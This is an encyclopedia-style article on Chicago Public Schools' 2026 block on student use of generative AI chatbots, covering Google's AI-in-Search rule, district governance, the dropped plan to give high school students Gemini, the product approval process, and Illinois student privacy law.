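# Chicago Public Schools' Block on Student Access to Generative AI in 2026

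## Chicago's school district, its Google accounts and the AI products involved

In 2026 Chicago Public Schools (CPS) blocked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini on the accounts it issues to students, but students still saw AI-written answers in Google Search. In November Google announced that, starting in 2027, students at schools that do not want AI in Search will not be able to use Search at all. By early December the district was preparing filters to remove AI from Google's results and had begun to look at other search engines.

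All three products are generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* reported the block, and The Chicago Focal's *Chicago Students Could Lose Google Search as District Weighs AI Ultimatum* (2026), an unsigned local news article, gives the district's reasons as privacy and safety. Google's rule applies well beyond Chicago. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* reports that critics, including New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accuse the company of pushing AI on American schools. News of the December plans comes from a school board committee meeting on December 3, which Kelleher (2026) covered in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* for a newsletter on Chicago school politics.

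### The district and the people who run it

CPS is the third-largest school district in the United States. It had 304,687 students on the 20th day of classes in the 2026-27 school year, which usually serves as the official count, according to WTTW News' *CPS Enrollment Drops by 11K Students* (2026). This was 11,537 fewer than a year earlier. Chicago Public Schools' *Stats and Facts* still gives the older count of 316,224 and lists 626 schools as of August 2026, including 473 elementary schools and 153 high schools. The district runs 520 of them itself. Another 99 are charter schools, which outside operators run with public money under contracts that the school board approves. The district employs 43,295 people, a little over half of them teachers, and counted about 72% of its students as economically disadvantaged in 2025-26.

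Macquline King heads the administration as superintendent and chief executive officer (CEO). Ed Wagner, the chief information technology officer, works under King and oversees student records, cybersecurity and the data networks in schools, according to Chicago Public Schools' *Executive Leadership*. Wagner's office also runs the district's web filter, software that blocks or alters web pages on a school's network or devices. The office supports more than 750,000 devices, or roughly two for every student and employee, and about 20,000 pieces of network equipment, according to Chicago Public Schools' *Information and Technology Services (ITS)*. It also trains staff in Google's products at events such as "Googlepalooza."

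The Chicago Board of Education, which oversees King, is moving from mayoral control to a fully elected membership. Chicago's mayor controlled the board for about 30 years. In 2024 voters elected 10 members, who joined 11 mayoral appointees, and the Chicago Board of Education's *Board Bios* describes the resulting 21-member board as the largest of any public school system in the country. Voters chose all 21 members in November 2026, and the winners take their seats in January 2027. The incoming president, Jessica Biggs, is a former CPS teacher and principal who already sits on the board, according to WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago's First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026). Her four-year term begins on January 15 under the state statute on the board, the Illinois General Assembly's *105 ILCS 5/34-3*.

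### Staff guidance and board policy

How firm the AI block is depends partly on how the board and King's office divide their work. According to Chalkbeat's *Chicago Board of Education 101* (2026), the board sets priorities, raises local property taxes, adopts the budget, approves union agreements and charter contracts, and hires and evaluates the CEO. King's central office handles most of the district's daily operations. Board members are unpaid and work about 25 to 30 hours a month, so they presumably rely heavily on Wagner's staff for technical matters such as web filtering.

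The board can overrule the administration, as it did in July 2026. King's office had laid off hundreds of staff to help close a budget deficit of more than $700 million. A narrow majority of the board voted to reverse the layoffs, assuming the state would send an extra $150 million.

The district has so far addressed AI through guidance from its staff, first issued to educators in 2024, which The Chicago Focal contrasts with a binding policy. The guidance still reads like a set of rules. Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance* covers employees, students, contractors, volunteers and outside vendors, and a companion CPS page makes school administrators responsible for overseeing how people use generative AI in their buildings. Staff committees also handle approvals. When a school wants to try a generative AI tool, one committee reviews the proposal, follows the trial and makes a recommendation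 to a second, the AI Steering Committee.

Guidance, unlike district policy, doesn't require a board vote. The board must gather public input before it changes a policy, and the CEO has to follow an adopted policy until the board votes again. The people who write guidance can rewrite it themselves. They can do so quickly, which is useful when products change every few months, but a new CEO, or the same one with a different view, could also loosen the rules without asking anybody. This gives parents who want a moratorium, a ban for a fixed period, a reason to seek it from the board.

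At the December 3 meeting, the committee heard that the district was working on a policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of big-city districts, and planned to bring it to the board. Kelleher gives no date. Unless the staff finish within weeks, the fully elected board will vote on it.

### How a school uses Google

CPS has long depended on Google. In September 2012, it replaced its separate email systems for students and teachers with Google's package for schools, with about 330,000 accounts, according to Google's promotional case study *Chicago Public Schools*. Much ordinary schoolwork now happens in that package, which Google now sells as Google Workspace for Education.

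Suppose a ninth-grader has a history assignment on the Great Chicago Fire of 1871. The student opens a Chromebook, a laptop built around Google's Chrome browser, and signs in with a student account, a Google login that the district issues and manages. This one login covers all the Google products the student uses for the assignment. The student finds the assignment in Google Classroom, where teachers post and collect work, and starts an essay in Google Docs, the word processor. The essay saves automatically to Google Drive, the file storage, where the teacher can read it and leave comments. The student researches the fire with Google Search in another browser tab.

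Because the district owns that login, it can decide which services the login gives access to. Technology staff do this in the Admin console, Google's control panel for managing a school's or company's accounts. They sort the accounts into groups, such as elementary students, high school students and teachers, and turn Google's services on or off for each group. A group's settings also apply to the smaller groups inside it unless staff change them there. A district can therefore give teachers Gemini and withhold it from students, though both use the same Docs and Drive.

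These settings apply wherever a student signs in with the school login, so Google's services have the same limits at home as in class. They don't apply when a student uses a personal account on a family computer or a phone, because the district doesn't control that account. The console also has no on-off setting for OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. To keep students from using those, a district has to block their web addresses in the browser or with its web filter.

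Another limit, the one behind the present dispute, is that the console contains only the switches Google chooses to build. If Google puts two features on one switch, a district cannot separate them there. The November rule ties Search to the AI inside it, so a district that objects can either go without Search or try to remove the AI with its own tools.

Leaving Google altogether would be much harder than changing search engines. Chicago's school district relies on Classroom, Drive and Docs and has spent heavily on Chromebooks, and The Chicago Focal judges that replacing all this would be a major undertaking. That seems right, given the number of devices and the district's budget shortfall. Search is only one of the Google products the district uses, and a Chromebook can open a rival search engine as easily as Google's.

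### What a student sees in each product

The ninth-grader now wants to know why the Great Chicago Fire spread so fast. The response depends on where the student types the question.

For most of its history, Google Search returned a list of links, each with a title, a web address and a line or two of text from the linked page. The student might see links to a history museum, an encyclopedia and a newspaper's anniversary article. The results page doesn't answer the question, so the student has to choose a link to open, decide whether to trust the source and find the passage about the wind.

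**AI Overviews** are AI-written summaries that Google places above the ordinary search results. CPS officials call them AI summaries. In this example, the student would read a short paragraph saying that the summer had been very dry, most of the city was built of wood, a strong wind blew from the southwest, and the fire crews were worn out from a large fire the night before. Small links lead to the web pages behind the summary, and the usual results follow below. The student typed the same words into the same search box and didn't ask for AI. Many students will have what they need without opening a page.

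**AI Mode** is a part of Google Search that answers questions in a conversation instead of returning a list of links. The student gets a longer explanation, with some links to sources and a box for the next question. The software keeps track of the conversation, so a student who has asked about the Great Chicago Fire can type "was it really a cow?" and get a reply about the O'Leary family's barn.

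**A chatbot** is a generative AI product that people use by typing or speaking to it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. A chatbot's answer about the fire would look much like the one in AI Mode, and the two kinds of product increasingly overlap. Teachers worry mostly about what the student can ask for next, which might be a quiz on the fire, a Spanish translation or the whole five-paragraph essay at a ninth-grade level. A chatbot sometimes searches the web before it answers, but when it relies only on what its model learned in training, the student may have no source to check. Gemini is also built into Google's other programs. *AI Tools*, Chicago Public Schools' guide to the products it has approved, shows Gemini as a diamond icon in the toolbars, so someone whose account includes it can open it while writing an essay.

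**Gemini Notebook**, Google's research assistant formerly called NotebookLM, answers from documents that the user supplies. The student would first upload, say, a textbook chapter and two letters by survivors. The answer would draw on those three documents and cite the passages it used. If none of them mentions the tired fire crews, the answer should leave them out. The documents can be PDFs, web pages, videos or audio files, and the product can turn them into a study guide, a mind map or a spoken overview. It can also look for new sources, according to the Chicago Public Schools guide.

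Google's Guided Learning feature, which also comes up in arguments about schools, is meant to lead a student through a problem step by step instead of giving the answer. If a student asked about the Great Chicago Fire, it might begin by asking what the student knows about how people built houses in 1871.

"Gemini" is the name of both Google's chatbot and the AI models behind it, which also power AI Overviews and AI Mode. A district can therefore turn off the Gemini chatbot for every student while Gemini models still generate answers at the top of students' search results. News reports on Chicago do not always distinguish between the products. Eng (2026) wrote in *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* that Google would not shut off AI Overviews in the school version of Search, and Wagner's filters target the same summaries. The Chicago Focal describes the gap in the district's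 block as Search's "default AI mode," which could mean either AI Mode or the AI Overviews that appear automatically.

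## What the district blocks and what it still allows

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) students "do not currently have direct access to generative AI at school," according to *Student Access to Generative AI*, part of the district's handbook for teachers, the Instructional GenAI Playbook. CPS blocks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on student accounts. CPS also blocks all outside generative AI products it has not approved on its network, for both students and employees.

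The district's guidance does not describe the settings behind these blocks. The network block probably applies to students' own phones when they use school Wi-Fi, but not when they use mobile data.

The block covers only "direct" student access, so students can still encounter AI in other ways. A class can watch a teacher use Gemini, some elementary students use a reading program that contains AI, and Google Search still shows students AI-written answers.

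### When the blocks began

The blocks do not seem to come from a single dated decision. CPS gives no start date in its guidance. In *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine*, Seminera (2026) wrote on November 11 only that the district had "recently" blocked student access. The CBS News report on student accounts also appeared after Google's announcement in early November, but its date doesn't show when the settings changed. Older documents narrow the timing somewhat.

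In January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, New York City, Los Angeles and Baltimore County were blocking it in their schools. Chicago was not yet blocking it, and a CPS spokesperson said the district was still reviewing the risks to students, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*.

Eighteen months later, Chicago Public Schools (CPS) was enthusiastic about AI. The *AI Guidebook* (2024), the district's first written guidance on the subject, gave students more independence as they got older. In elementary school, the teacher would operate the AI in front of the class. Middle school students would use AI tools themselves, such as a math tutor, under supervision. High school students would work with AI independently, getting feedback on essay drafts or asking about derivatives until they understood them. In one science example, teachers arranged "unsupervised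 use" for research projects. CPS said it was committed to "fully integrating GenAI for the 2025–2026 school year."

The guidebook already limited students and staff to approved products, but it didn't mention blocking unapproved ones on the network. CPS probably added that block, or at least began describing it publicly, after July 2024.

The 2024 guidebook listed Gemini as closed to anyone under 18, and so did a version of the Chicago Public Schools guidance that was online in March 2026. Most students therefore had no official access before the block. The district planned to give Gemini to high school students in the fall of 2026 but dropped the plan, so "blocking" Gemini may largely have meant leaving it off.

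By late June 2026, CPS had announced the playbook on the web page for its *AI Guidebook*. If the playbook included the sentence about direct access from the start, the district had settled on its rule by the beginning of summer, about four months before the news reports. But staff could have added the sentence later.

The rule is staff guidance and is not based on a board vote on AI. According to Chicago Public Schools' *AI at CPS*, the Office of Teaching and Learning and Wagner's technology department issue the guidance together under the board's Information Security Policy. The policy's number, 19-0828-P01, suggests that the board adopted it in August 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. The two departments say they will review the guidance every three months. They have also toned down the 2024 promise, and CPS now says it is "steadily integrating" generative AI.

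### What staff and students can still use

Employees can use three general-purpose products: Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. Gemini is the district's approved chatbot, according to the Chicago Public Schools (CPS) list of approved tools. Copilot runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a teacher who prefers ChatGPT or Claude can use much the same technology under the district's contract. But the teacher has to sign in through Microsoft. The contract's privacy terms don't cover a personal account, even one created with a CPS email address.

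Chicago Public Schools encourages staff to use Gemini for paperwork. Its August training event, *CPS Googlepalooza 2026* (2026), offered teachers, clerks and support staff an hour-long session on how to do this.

Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Educators and Staff* allows staff to enter confidential data, such as student records, only into products whose makers have signed a privacy agreement with the district. The 2024 guidebook banned entering such data into any generative AI product, so CPS has relaxed this rule while continuing to block student access. Staff must also disclose their use of AI and check its output for errors and bias. The district's *Instructional Practice with AI* tells teachers to treat all output as a rough draft and never to paste it straight from a chatbot into a document.

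Students can take part when a teacher runs the software on a shared screen, though none of them has a private conversation with the chatbot. In one lesson that CPS suggests, the teacher sets up a "Gem," a version of Gemini with saved instructions, to answer as a character from a novel. Students propose interview questions, the teacher types them in, and the class discusses the answers. In another, students tell the teacher what to ask Google's image generator, Nano Banana, for a picture to go with a text, and then judge the result.

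CPS also wants students to learn about AI without using it. Its curriculum, Skyline, has lessons on AI, and the playbook recommends "unplugged" activities that need no computer. For grades 3 to 5, these are classroom games from the nonprofit aiEDU. For middle school, a Northwestern University design studio offers activities with paper, glue and string. The Tech, a science center in California, has a 45-minute lesson on machine learning, the method by which software finds patterns in data. Even a strict moratorium on generative AI would still allow these lessons, because students don't use it in them.

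The rule is harder to apply to approved educational software that contains AI. The best-known example is Amira, an AI-assisted reading program that CPS kept in elementary schools when it dropped the Gemini plan. Eng (2026), in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*, reported that officials consider Amira consistent with the district's guidance, but Illinois Families for Public Schools (IFPS), the parent group campaigning for a three-year moratorium, remains concerned about it. Eng calls Amira only "AI-assisted," which leaves open whether it generates new content and so counts as generative AI. If it does, "no direct access" means only no direct access to general-purpose chatbots, a much narrower rule.

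Chicago Public Schools' *AI General Guidance for All Stakeholders* lets parents opt their children out of specific generative AI tools through a process at each school. Schools can use a form they already have or adapt a sample from the district. Teachers must then prepare another activity for that student. A parent who never sees the form has in effect agreed, so parents' ability to opt out depends partly on how well each school tells them about it. CPS also doesn't explain whether a child whose parents have opted out should leave the room when the teacher shows Gemini on the screen.

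### How a product gets approved

Approval starts with the EdTech Catalog, the district's list of educational software, which shows each product's approval status. The catalog contains hundreds of products, including some that failed the review, and CPS updates it every July. The district bases this system on the Illinois Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA), which governs how school software handles student data.

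Approval means that a product meets the district's standards for privacy, security and confidentiality, but it does not guarantee that the product is accurate, unbiased or good for learning. Both the staff guidance and Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Students* make this point, and they refer readers to badges in the catalog that show where a tool may fall short of academic standards. The gap is significant for generative AI because a tool can keep a student's data safe and still give the student a wrong answer.

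If the catalog has nothing suitable, a school can propose a new product. CPS asks for proposals once a year. Before anyone can use the product, its maker must sign a contract and a data-sharing agreement with the district. For generative AI, the maker promises not to train its models on anything people type into the product and not to store those interactions. CPS warns that the process can take up to a year and a half.

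Each product needs its own agreement, even when it runs on a model the district already uses. The Chicago Public Schools introduction to AI compares the product to a car and the model to its engine. Many companies license Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude for their own software, and the district's contract with Google doesn't guarantee how those companies handle the data they receive.

A trial in schools brings a further review, by a committee on AI in teaching called the Instructional Practice AI Operating Committee:

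1. Before the trial, the committee checks the proposal against the district's five-year plan and its scoring guide for AI projects. It looks at who will take part, what data the school will collect, what support teachers and students will get, and how the school will measure success.
2. During the trial, the committee divides the time into three phases. At the end of each, it assesses what worked, what people learned and what effect the product had.
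3. Afterwards, the committee analyzes the effects on teachers and students and sends a recommendation to the AI Steering Committee.

According to the Chicago Public Schools membership list, the steering committee includes Wagner, the chief operating officer, a lawyer, officials for purchasing and information security, two principals and an assistant principal.

Five products are in trials, according to Chicago Public Schools' *Active Generative AI Pilots*. Google's Gemini tools for Classroom and other school programs are one. The other four are mainly for teachers:

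- Parlay generates topics, summaries and follow-up questions for class discussions.
- PASTA, a project with several universities, scores open-ended science answers and suggests how to group students for reteaching.
- Scratch Encore, from the University of Chicago, lets teachers change the theme of computer science lessons.
- Brisk drafts feedback for a whole class at once.

A teacher can therefore make AI a significant part of a student's education even if the student never opens a chatbot. For instance, PASTA could affect which group a child works in. CPS hopes PASTA's consistent scoring will reduce teachers' biases, which a trial could test.

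The district also builds its own software and says it prefers to do so for high-stakes uses. Its CPS Assist chatbots serve the transportation, human resources and technology departments, and the district is developing another for its Skyline curriculum.

### Three cases

CPS blocks a 16-year-old high school student from using ChatGPT on a school account or the school network, even with a parent's permission. OpenAI allows students that age to use ChatGPT with a parent's consent, and in August 2026 it released a version for teenagers. Education Week (2026) reported that this version runs on personal accounts, not school district accounts.

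The alternatives are mostly closed to students. Anthropic bars minors from Claude. Google allows students of all ages to use Gemini in schools, but CPS keeps it off student accounts. Microsoft lets districts turn on Copilot for students 13 and older, but CPS lists it as closed to anyone under 18.

At home, the student can open ChatGPT on a personal account, but the rules on schoolwork still apply. Students may use only CPS-approved products, need the teacher's permission to use AI for academic work, and must cite the AI and explain how they used it. Failing to cite it violates the Student Code of Conduct. The school would normally hear the student's side and try to reach the parents before deciding on a penalty.

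Proving that a student used AI could be difficult. In its 2024 guidebook, CPS warned that software for detecting AI-written text often flags honest work and can be especially unreliable for students still learning English. The district advised schools to look at the writing process and talk to the student.

The second person is a biology teacher who uploads a textbook chapter to Gemini Notebook and asks for a study guide and an audio overview for a class on cells. The current guidance allows this because it bans entering copyrighted material only into products without a data agreement, and CPS itself suggests turning a textbook chapter into a podcast. The same upload would have broken the rules in 2024.

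The teacher then has to check the study guide against the chapter and rewrite it where necessary. CPS recommends telling students that AI helped and suggests printing the prompt as a footnote on the handout. In class, the teacher can put the notebook on the screen and type in students' questions about mitochondria. But the teacher can't send students a link to use the notebook on their own Chromebooks, because that would be direct access.

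Finally, suppose a principal wants an AI tutor that gives each student algebra practice problems. The principal first checks the catalog. If the tutor has already failed the review, the principal has to choose something else. If it isn't listed, the principal proposes it in the district's yearly round, and the company has to negotiate a data agreement even if the tutor runs on Gemini. The school would also need a plan for the trial, including a way to tell whether students' algebra improved.

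A proposal made in December 2026 could take until June 2028. By then, some of the students the principal had in mind would have graduated. The company would probably have replaced the model inside the tutor several times, so the district might approve a rather different product from the one it first examined. The wait gives the district time to learn from problems elsewhere, but it also gives schools a reason to keep using software already in the catalog, even if better software exists.

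Even an approved tutor of this kind might not be allowed, because it would give students direct access to generative AI, which the playbook prohibits for now. CPS doesn't say whether approval would create an exception. Amira's use in elementary schools suggests that a program with a narrow purpose has a better chance than a general chatbot. The district also has not ruled out Gemini in individual schools. Eng quotes a CPS document that describes "potential rollouts tailored to their specific needs."

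### Where the district's pages conflict

The playbook tells teachers that students don't have direct access at school to chatbots or to Gemini Deep Research, a feature that searches many sources and writes a report. But the student guidance, on the same website, recommends Deep Research as a research tool. It also suggests that students brainstorm with generative AI, ask it for ideas when they have writer's block and get immediate feedback on first drafts. A parent who read only the student guidance would think that students can use chatbots.

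Much of the list dates from 2024, but CPS has revised it since. The guidebook used to call AI a "brainstorming partner" and an "interactive tutor," and now calls it a "brainstorming tool" and an "interactive study tool." Staff evidently considered how students should regard AI and removed words that made it sound like a person. They also replaced the research product Perplexity with Gemini Deep Research, but they kept activities that the district's own blocks prevent at school.

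The age table creates a similar problem. In March 2026 it listed Gemini as closed to anyone under 18. CPS later changed the entry, and the table now lists Gemini and Gemini Notebook as available to students with parental consent. That version was still online in late November, after the news of the block. Since March, CPS has also added a warning above the table that a listing "does not imply District approval."

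The table most likely records the companies' rules, while the playbook records the district's. Google opened Gemini to younger students, and CPS updated the entry. This explains the Gemini entry but fits Copilot less well. The table lists Copilot as closed to minors, even though Microsoft would allow teenagers to use it if the district turned it on.

The student guidance may also be consistent with the playbook. It allows only approved, age-appropriate products, and only with a teacher's permission, so the suggestions may describe what students can do once the district provides such a product. The vision statement in the introduction to Chicago Public Schools' *Instructional GenAI Playbook* describes students using AI to personalize their learning, get feedback and help with research. The district seems to regard the block as a step toward student use, which is quite different from what the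 parents seeking a moratorium want.

Still, families shouldn't have to compare several web pages to work this out, and it isn't obvious which page takes priority. Chicago Public Schools' *CPS AI Library* describes the guidebook as the core document and the playbooks as more detailed guides to particular uses. The guidebook's more permissive advice therefore seems to rank higher, although the playbook is more specific about classrooms.

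The blocks keep students from opening Gemini at school, whatever the guidance suggests, so the confusion matters more at home. A student who brainstorms an essay with a personal chatbot account is doing something the district recommends, but probably with a product it hasn't approved for students. If a teacher objects, the school has to decide what the student should have understood.

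## The dropped plan to give high school students Gemini

In the spring of 2026, Chicago Public Schools (CPS) was planning to turn on the Gemini chatbot in high school students' Google Classroom accounts for the 2026-27 school year. CPS withdrew the plan before any students got access, and says it did so in May. Teachers heard about the withdrawal only in August, days before classes began. By then, a parent group was campaigning against the rollout.

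### The trial and the decision in May

CPS first tried Gemini with a small group of teachers. Eng reported that teachers at three schools joined a program called Gemini Early Adopters. This appears to be the Google trial on CPS's list of pilots. The district described that trial as a "comprehensive pilot program" to evaluate Gemini in Classroom and Google's other school software "before considering a District-wide implementation."

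The teachers tested Gemini without giving their students access, so they could judge whether the software saved them time and whether its quizzes matched their lessons, but not whether students would ask it for comments on a draft or for the whole essay. Three schools is also a small sample in a district of 626. CPS does not seem to have published the results or named the schools.

According to Eng, CPS's own AI committees questioned whether the district was ready for the chatbot. Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026) gives the fullest official explanation. CPS told Chalkbeat that officials had considered "an aspirational plan" but put it on hold in May because of feedback from teachers. The district wanted "to prioritize individual school readiness and educator training."

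It isn't clear how the teachers' views reached the people making the decision. Chicago Public Schools lists 23 members of the AI Steering Committee, only three of whom work in schools. The teachers in the trial may have reported to the committee that reviews pilots.

Getting a high school ready would take a lot of work. Teachers would need to know how to set assignments for students who have a chatbot open while they work. The school would need to contact parents about consent and prepare other work for students whose parents refused. Some districts started on this over the summer. Jiang (2026) reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that Cumberland County in North Carolina trained principals, counselors and teachers in AI literacy. In May, CPS had about three months to do the same for its high schools, so the committees' doubts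 would seem reasonable even if Gemini had worked perfectly.

CPS's descriptions of the episode don't quite fit together. Officials told Chalkbeat that they weighed the plan only briefly, but it involved a trial in three schools and questions from several committees. They may have meant that they only briefly considered giving Gemini to every high school at once. A plan "on hold" is also easier to revive than one the district has "scrapped," the word Eng used.

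### What parents and teachers heard in August

Parents started hearing about the rollout roughly three months after CPS says it stopped the plan. Illinois Families for Public Schools (IFPS), which was asking school board candidates to pledge support for a three-year moratorium, began publicizing the Gemini plan in early August. Its candidate scorecard, *CPS Board Candidates*, listed "the Gemini rollout for high schoolers" among the things a moratorium would pause. On August 13, IFPS put a tool online for parents to write to the district.

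Five days later, the dispute reached the local news. IFPS executive director Cassie Creswell said CPS was "on the verge of" putting a chatbot that could do homework on every high school student's Chromebook, according to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026). CPS spokesperson Mary Ann Fergus called the group's claims "inaccurate and highly misleading" and said the district was not installing chatbots for high school students.

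CPS repeated the denial to FOX Chicago the same day. In the station's story, *Parent group pushes for tighter AI limits in Chicago schools*, the district also referred readers to its published guidebook, including the AI Access Overview. Neither outlet quoted CPS acknowledging that it had ever planned a rollout, so a parent who read these stories could have concluded that IFPS had invented the plan.

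Teachers learned that week that the district had dropped the plan. Classes began on Monday, August 24. IFPS thanked the district for a "rapid reversal" and suggested that its own campaign had contributed. Creswell later described the decision as an early win.

Illinois Families for Public Schools also used the episode to argue for a chief privacy officer. According to its *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*, Jen Jones, a member of the group's board, complained of a "messy, confusing reversal" and said too many departments shared responsibility for student data. A privacy officer might not have prevented the confusion, which was about what CPS had decided and when. But a single official responsible for such decisions could at least have informed parents in May.

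### Which account the documents support

IFPS and CPS disagree mainly about timing. IFPS, which dates its publicity to early August, believed the rollout was going ahead until its campaign began. CPS says it had already dropped the plan, or at least put it on hold, in May. If so, the letters can't have caused the decision.

Fergus's denial on August 18 lends some support to CPS's account. By then the AI Access Overview also stated that the district "has shifted to a future-readiness model" of working with individual schools. The file's timestamp suggests that IFPS posted a copy of the Overview that day. If the letters changed the district's mind, CPS would have had to make a new decision, rewrite the document and prepare its answer to reporters within five days. This is possible because staff can change guidance without a board vote, but it would have been quick for a district that sends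 AI proposals through two committees.

None of this proves the May date, however. The words "has shifted" could describe a change in May or one made on August 17.

On August 12, the day before the letter tool appeared, Chicago Public Schools' website had a table of approved AI products with the phrase "Set to be Released for Back-to-School" in the row for Gemini. The district was probably promising examples of what staff could make with Gemini, since employees already had access to it and the phrase seems to belong to the table's last column, which is for sample outputs. In that column, the entry for Microsoft's Copilot reads "No exemplar outputs," and the one for Gemini Notebook names a sample podcast. However, a worried parent could easily have read the phrase as a release date for students.

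Two other pages from that day are also ambiguous. CPS still listed the Gemini trial as active, which could mean that the evaluation was continuing or that nobody had updated the page. The playbook for teachers already included the sentence about students' lack of direct access. This was before the letters, but also before the first day of school, when a rollout would have started. The same passage told teachers that parents "will be able to opt-out" of their children's access, and the future tense suggests that the writer expected students to get access at some point.

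CPS probably did stop the plan in the spring, as it says. Its explanation is specific, and its denial came very soon after the campaign began. But the evidence that it did so in May is mostly the district's own statements, made after the plan had become controversial. A dated committee recommendation or an email to principals would establish the date, but neither seems to be public.

IFPS's campaign may still have pushed CPS into announcing in August a decision it had already made. The district had apparently gone about three months without making the decision widely known, and teachers heard about it within days of the group's letters and the news coverage.

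### Gemini at individual schools

Under the future-readiness model, CPS no longer plans to give all high schools Gemini on the same date. It works with individual schools and may turn on the chatbot at those it judges prepared. Eng reported in August that this could still happen during the 2026-27 school year.

Turning on Gemini for a single school would be fairly easy technically. Staff can put the school's students in their own group in the Admin console and turn on Gemini only for that group. The district already has a data agreement with Google, so the school wouldn't face the long wait for a new product. It would still need the parental consent that Chicago Public Schools lists for students under 18.

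By early December 2026, no school was publicly known to have received Gemini for its students. A school that wanted it would presumably need an exception to the block on student accounts. A small trial could have gone unnoticed, but the parents following the issue would have had good reason to publicize one.

CPS has kept preparing for students to use AI. The district told Chalkbeat that a group of high school students spent the summer designing a Student Voice AI Council and drafting an AI playbook for students.

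The school-by-school approach addresses the committees' doubts about readiness fairly well, since one school can train its teachers while another waits. It could also make access uneven, because a school with a keen principal and time for training might get Gemini years before one that is short of staff. Parents will find it hard to tell whether their school is close to ready unless CPS publishes its requirements for readiness.

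### Google's change in August

While Chicago was arguing about the plan, Google changed who could use Gemini in Classroom, a set of AI features inside Google Classroom with its own setting in the Admin console. Google launched the features for teachers in 2025 and later extended them to college students aged 18 and over. On August 4, Google (2026) announced that from August 10 it would open the features to students of all ages whose administrators had already given them access to its AI products.

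These students see a Gemini tab in Classroom. They can use it to turn course materials into flashcards, practice quizzes and study guides, to ask for help with math and writing assignments, and to generate images.

Whether a student sees the tab depends on three conditions, which Google sets out in Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*:

- The account has the role of student in Classroom.
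- Gemini in Classroom is on.
- The Gemini app, Gemini Notebook or both are on.

In August Google changed the default for the second condition, making Gemini in Classroom on by default for everyone. It had previously been on by default only for students aged 18 and over. If a district had already turned it off for students under 18, it stayed off for them. If the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook were both off, Classroom hid the tab even if Gemini in Classroom was on.

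A district that kept both products off student accounts therefore didn't have to do anything. If a district had allowed either one, its students could also have seen a Gemini tab beside their assignments from August 10, unless someone had turned it off. A district might, for example, have allowed only Gemini Notebook, reasoning that a tool that answers from a student's own documents is less likely to write an essay from nothing, and its students could still have seen the tab.

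Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that districts had to decide almost immediately whether to prohibit the feature, without the time they would normally have to consider it. According to Jiang, Google responded that it announced the plan in June and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. Both points are true, but June is a poor time to reach schools. An Ohio high school principal told Jiang he had learned of the change from a news story.

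Google's record may also have made the June announcement easy to ignore. According to Robbie Torney in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, the company had said that Gemini would be on by default for the 2025 back-to-school season but didn't follow through. Torney, who heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, argues that Google's approach "defaults to adoption rather than permission." The institute had rated the school version of Gemini "High Risk."

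The effect in Chicago would have depended on what CPS had planned to turn on. News reports describe Gemini in students' "Google Classroom accounts," but in May most high school students were still too young to use Gemini in Classroom. CPS may have meant the separate Gemini app, or Google may have told CPS about upcoming changes to access.

If CPS had turned on the app over the summer, the Gemini tab would have appeared in high school students' Classroom accounts two weeks before the first day of school, unless staff had already turned it off. Staff could still have removed it for all high school students with one setting, which takes up to 24 hours to apply. But they would first have had to notice the change, find out what the tab did and decide whether the original approval covered it, while getting ready to open hundreds of schools.

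The spring trial would have been little help with that decision, because the teachers had tested Gemini without students and Google had not yet opened the student tab to anyone under 18. The August version was not going to last either. In November Google said that its step-by-step Guided Learning feature would become the default chatbot in Classroom, according to *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026).

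## The district's reasons and the evidence for them

In the teacher playbook passage that announces its rule against direct student access, Chicago Public Schools (CPS) calls the "cognitive and socioemotional risks" of student use "rightfully concerning." It also says that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI "have yet to establish guardrails" that meet its expectations for "student safety and equitable use." The district's other guidance describes the risks as over-reliance, meaning that a student might turn to a chatbot first for every task, or for emotional support. CPS also warns parents about over-reliance in its *AI Guidance for Families*.

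The Chicago Focal reported privacy as one of the district's reasons, but it doesn't appear in that passage. CPS cites privacy for a separate rule, the network block on unapproved products. In its general guidance, CPS tells people to assume that a company will train its models on whatever they type unless it has a data agreement with the district. Google has one for Gemini, so privacy is a weaker reason for blocking Gemini than for blocking products without an agreement.

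### What privacy law requires

The main state law is SOPPA, which applies to "operators." The *Annual Notice to Parents about Educational Technology Vendors* from District 113, in suburban Chicago, describes these as companies whose websites, apps or online services are designed, marketed and mainly used for schools. Besides names and grades, the law covers identifying details such as a student's location, voice recordings, searches and food purchases, according to the Illinois Association of School Boards' *Legal Matters*.

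Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Operator duties*, a company selling a program that comments on student essays, for example, must have a written agreement with the district before any student data is transferred. Clicking "accept" on online terms can count as a written agreement. The agreement must list the types of data involved, describe the product and state who pays if a breach is the company's fault. The company must keep its security at or above industry standards and delete or return data it no longer needs. Twice a year, it must also give the district an updated list of any other companies that receive the data.

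Under the Illinois General Assembly's *School duties*, the district must also post the agreement online within 10 business days and explain in plain language what data it collects and who receives it. If a parent asks, the district must have the company delete the child's data, unless records laws require someone to keep it. After a breach, the company has 30 days to tell the district, which has another 30 to tell parents, so a family could wait two months. The law allows but doesn't require a district to appoint a privacy officer, the post that IFPS wants CPS to create.

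Two federal laws also apply. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 generally bars schools that receive federal money from releasing student records without a parent's consent. It makes an exception for "school officials," which can include an outside company doing work that school staff would otherwise do. SOPPA requires such a company to state in its contract that it is acting as a school official under the school's direct control.

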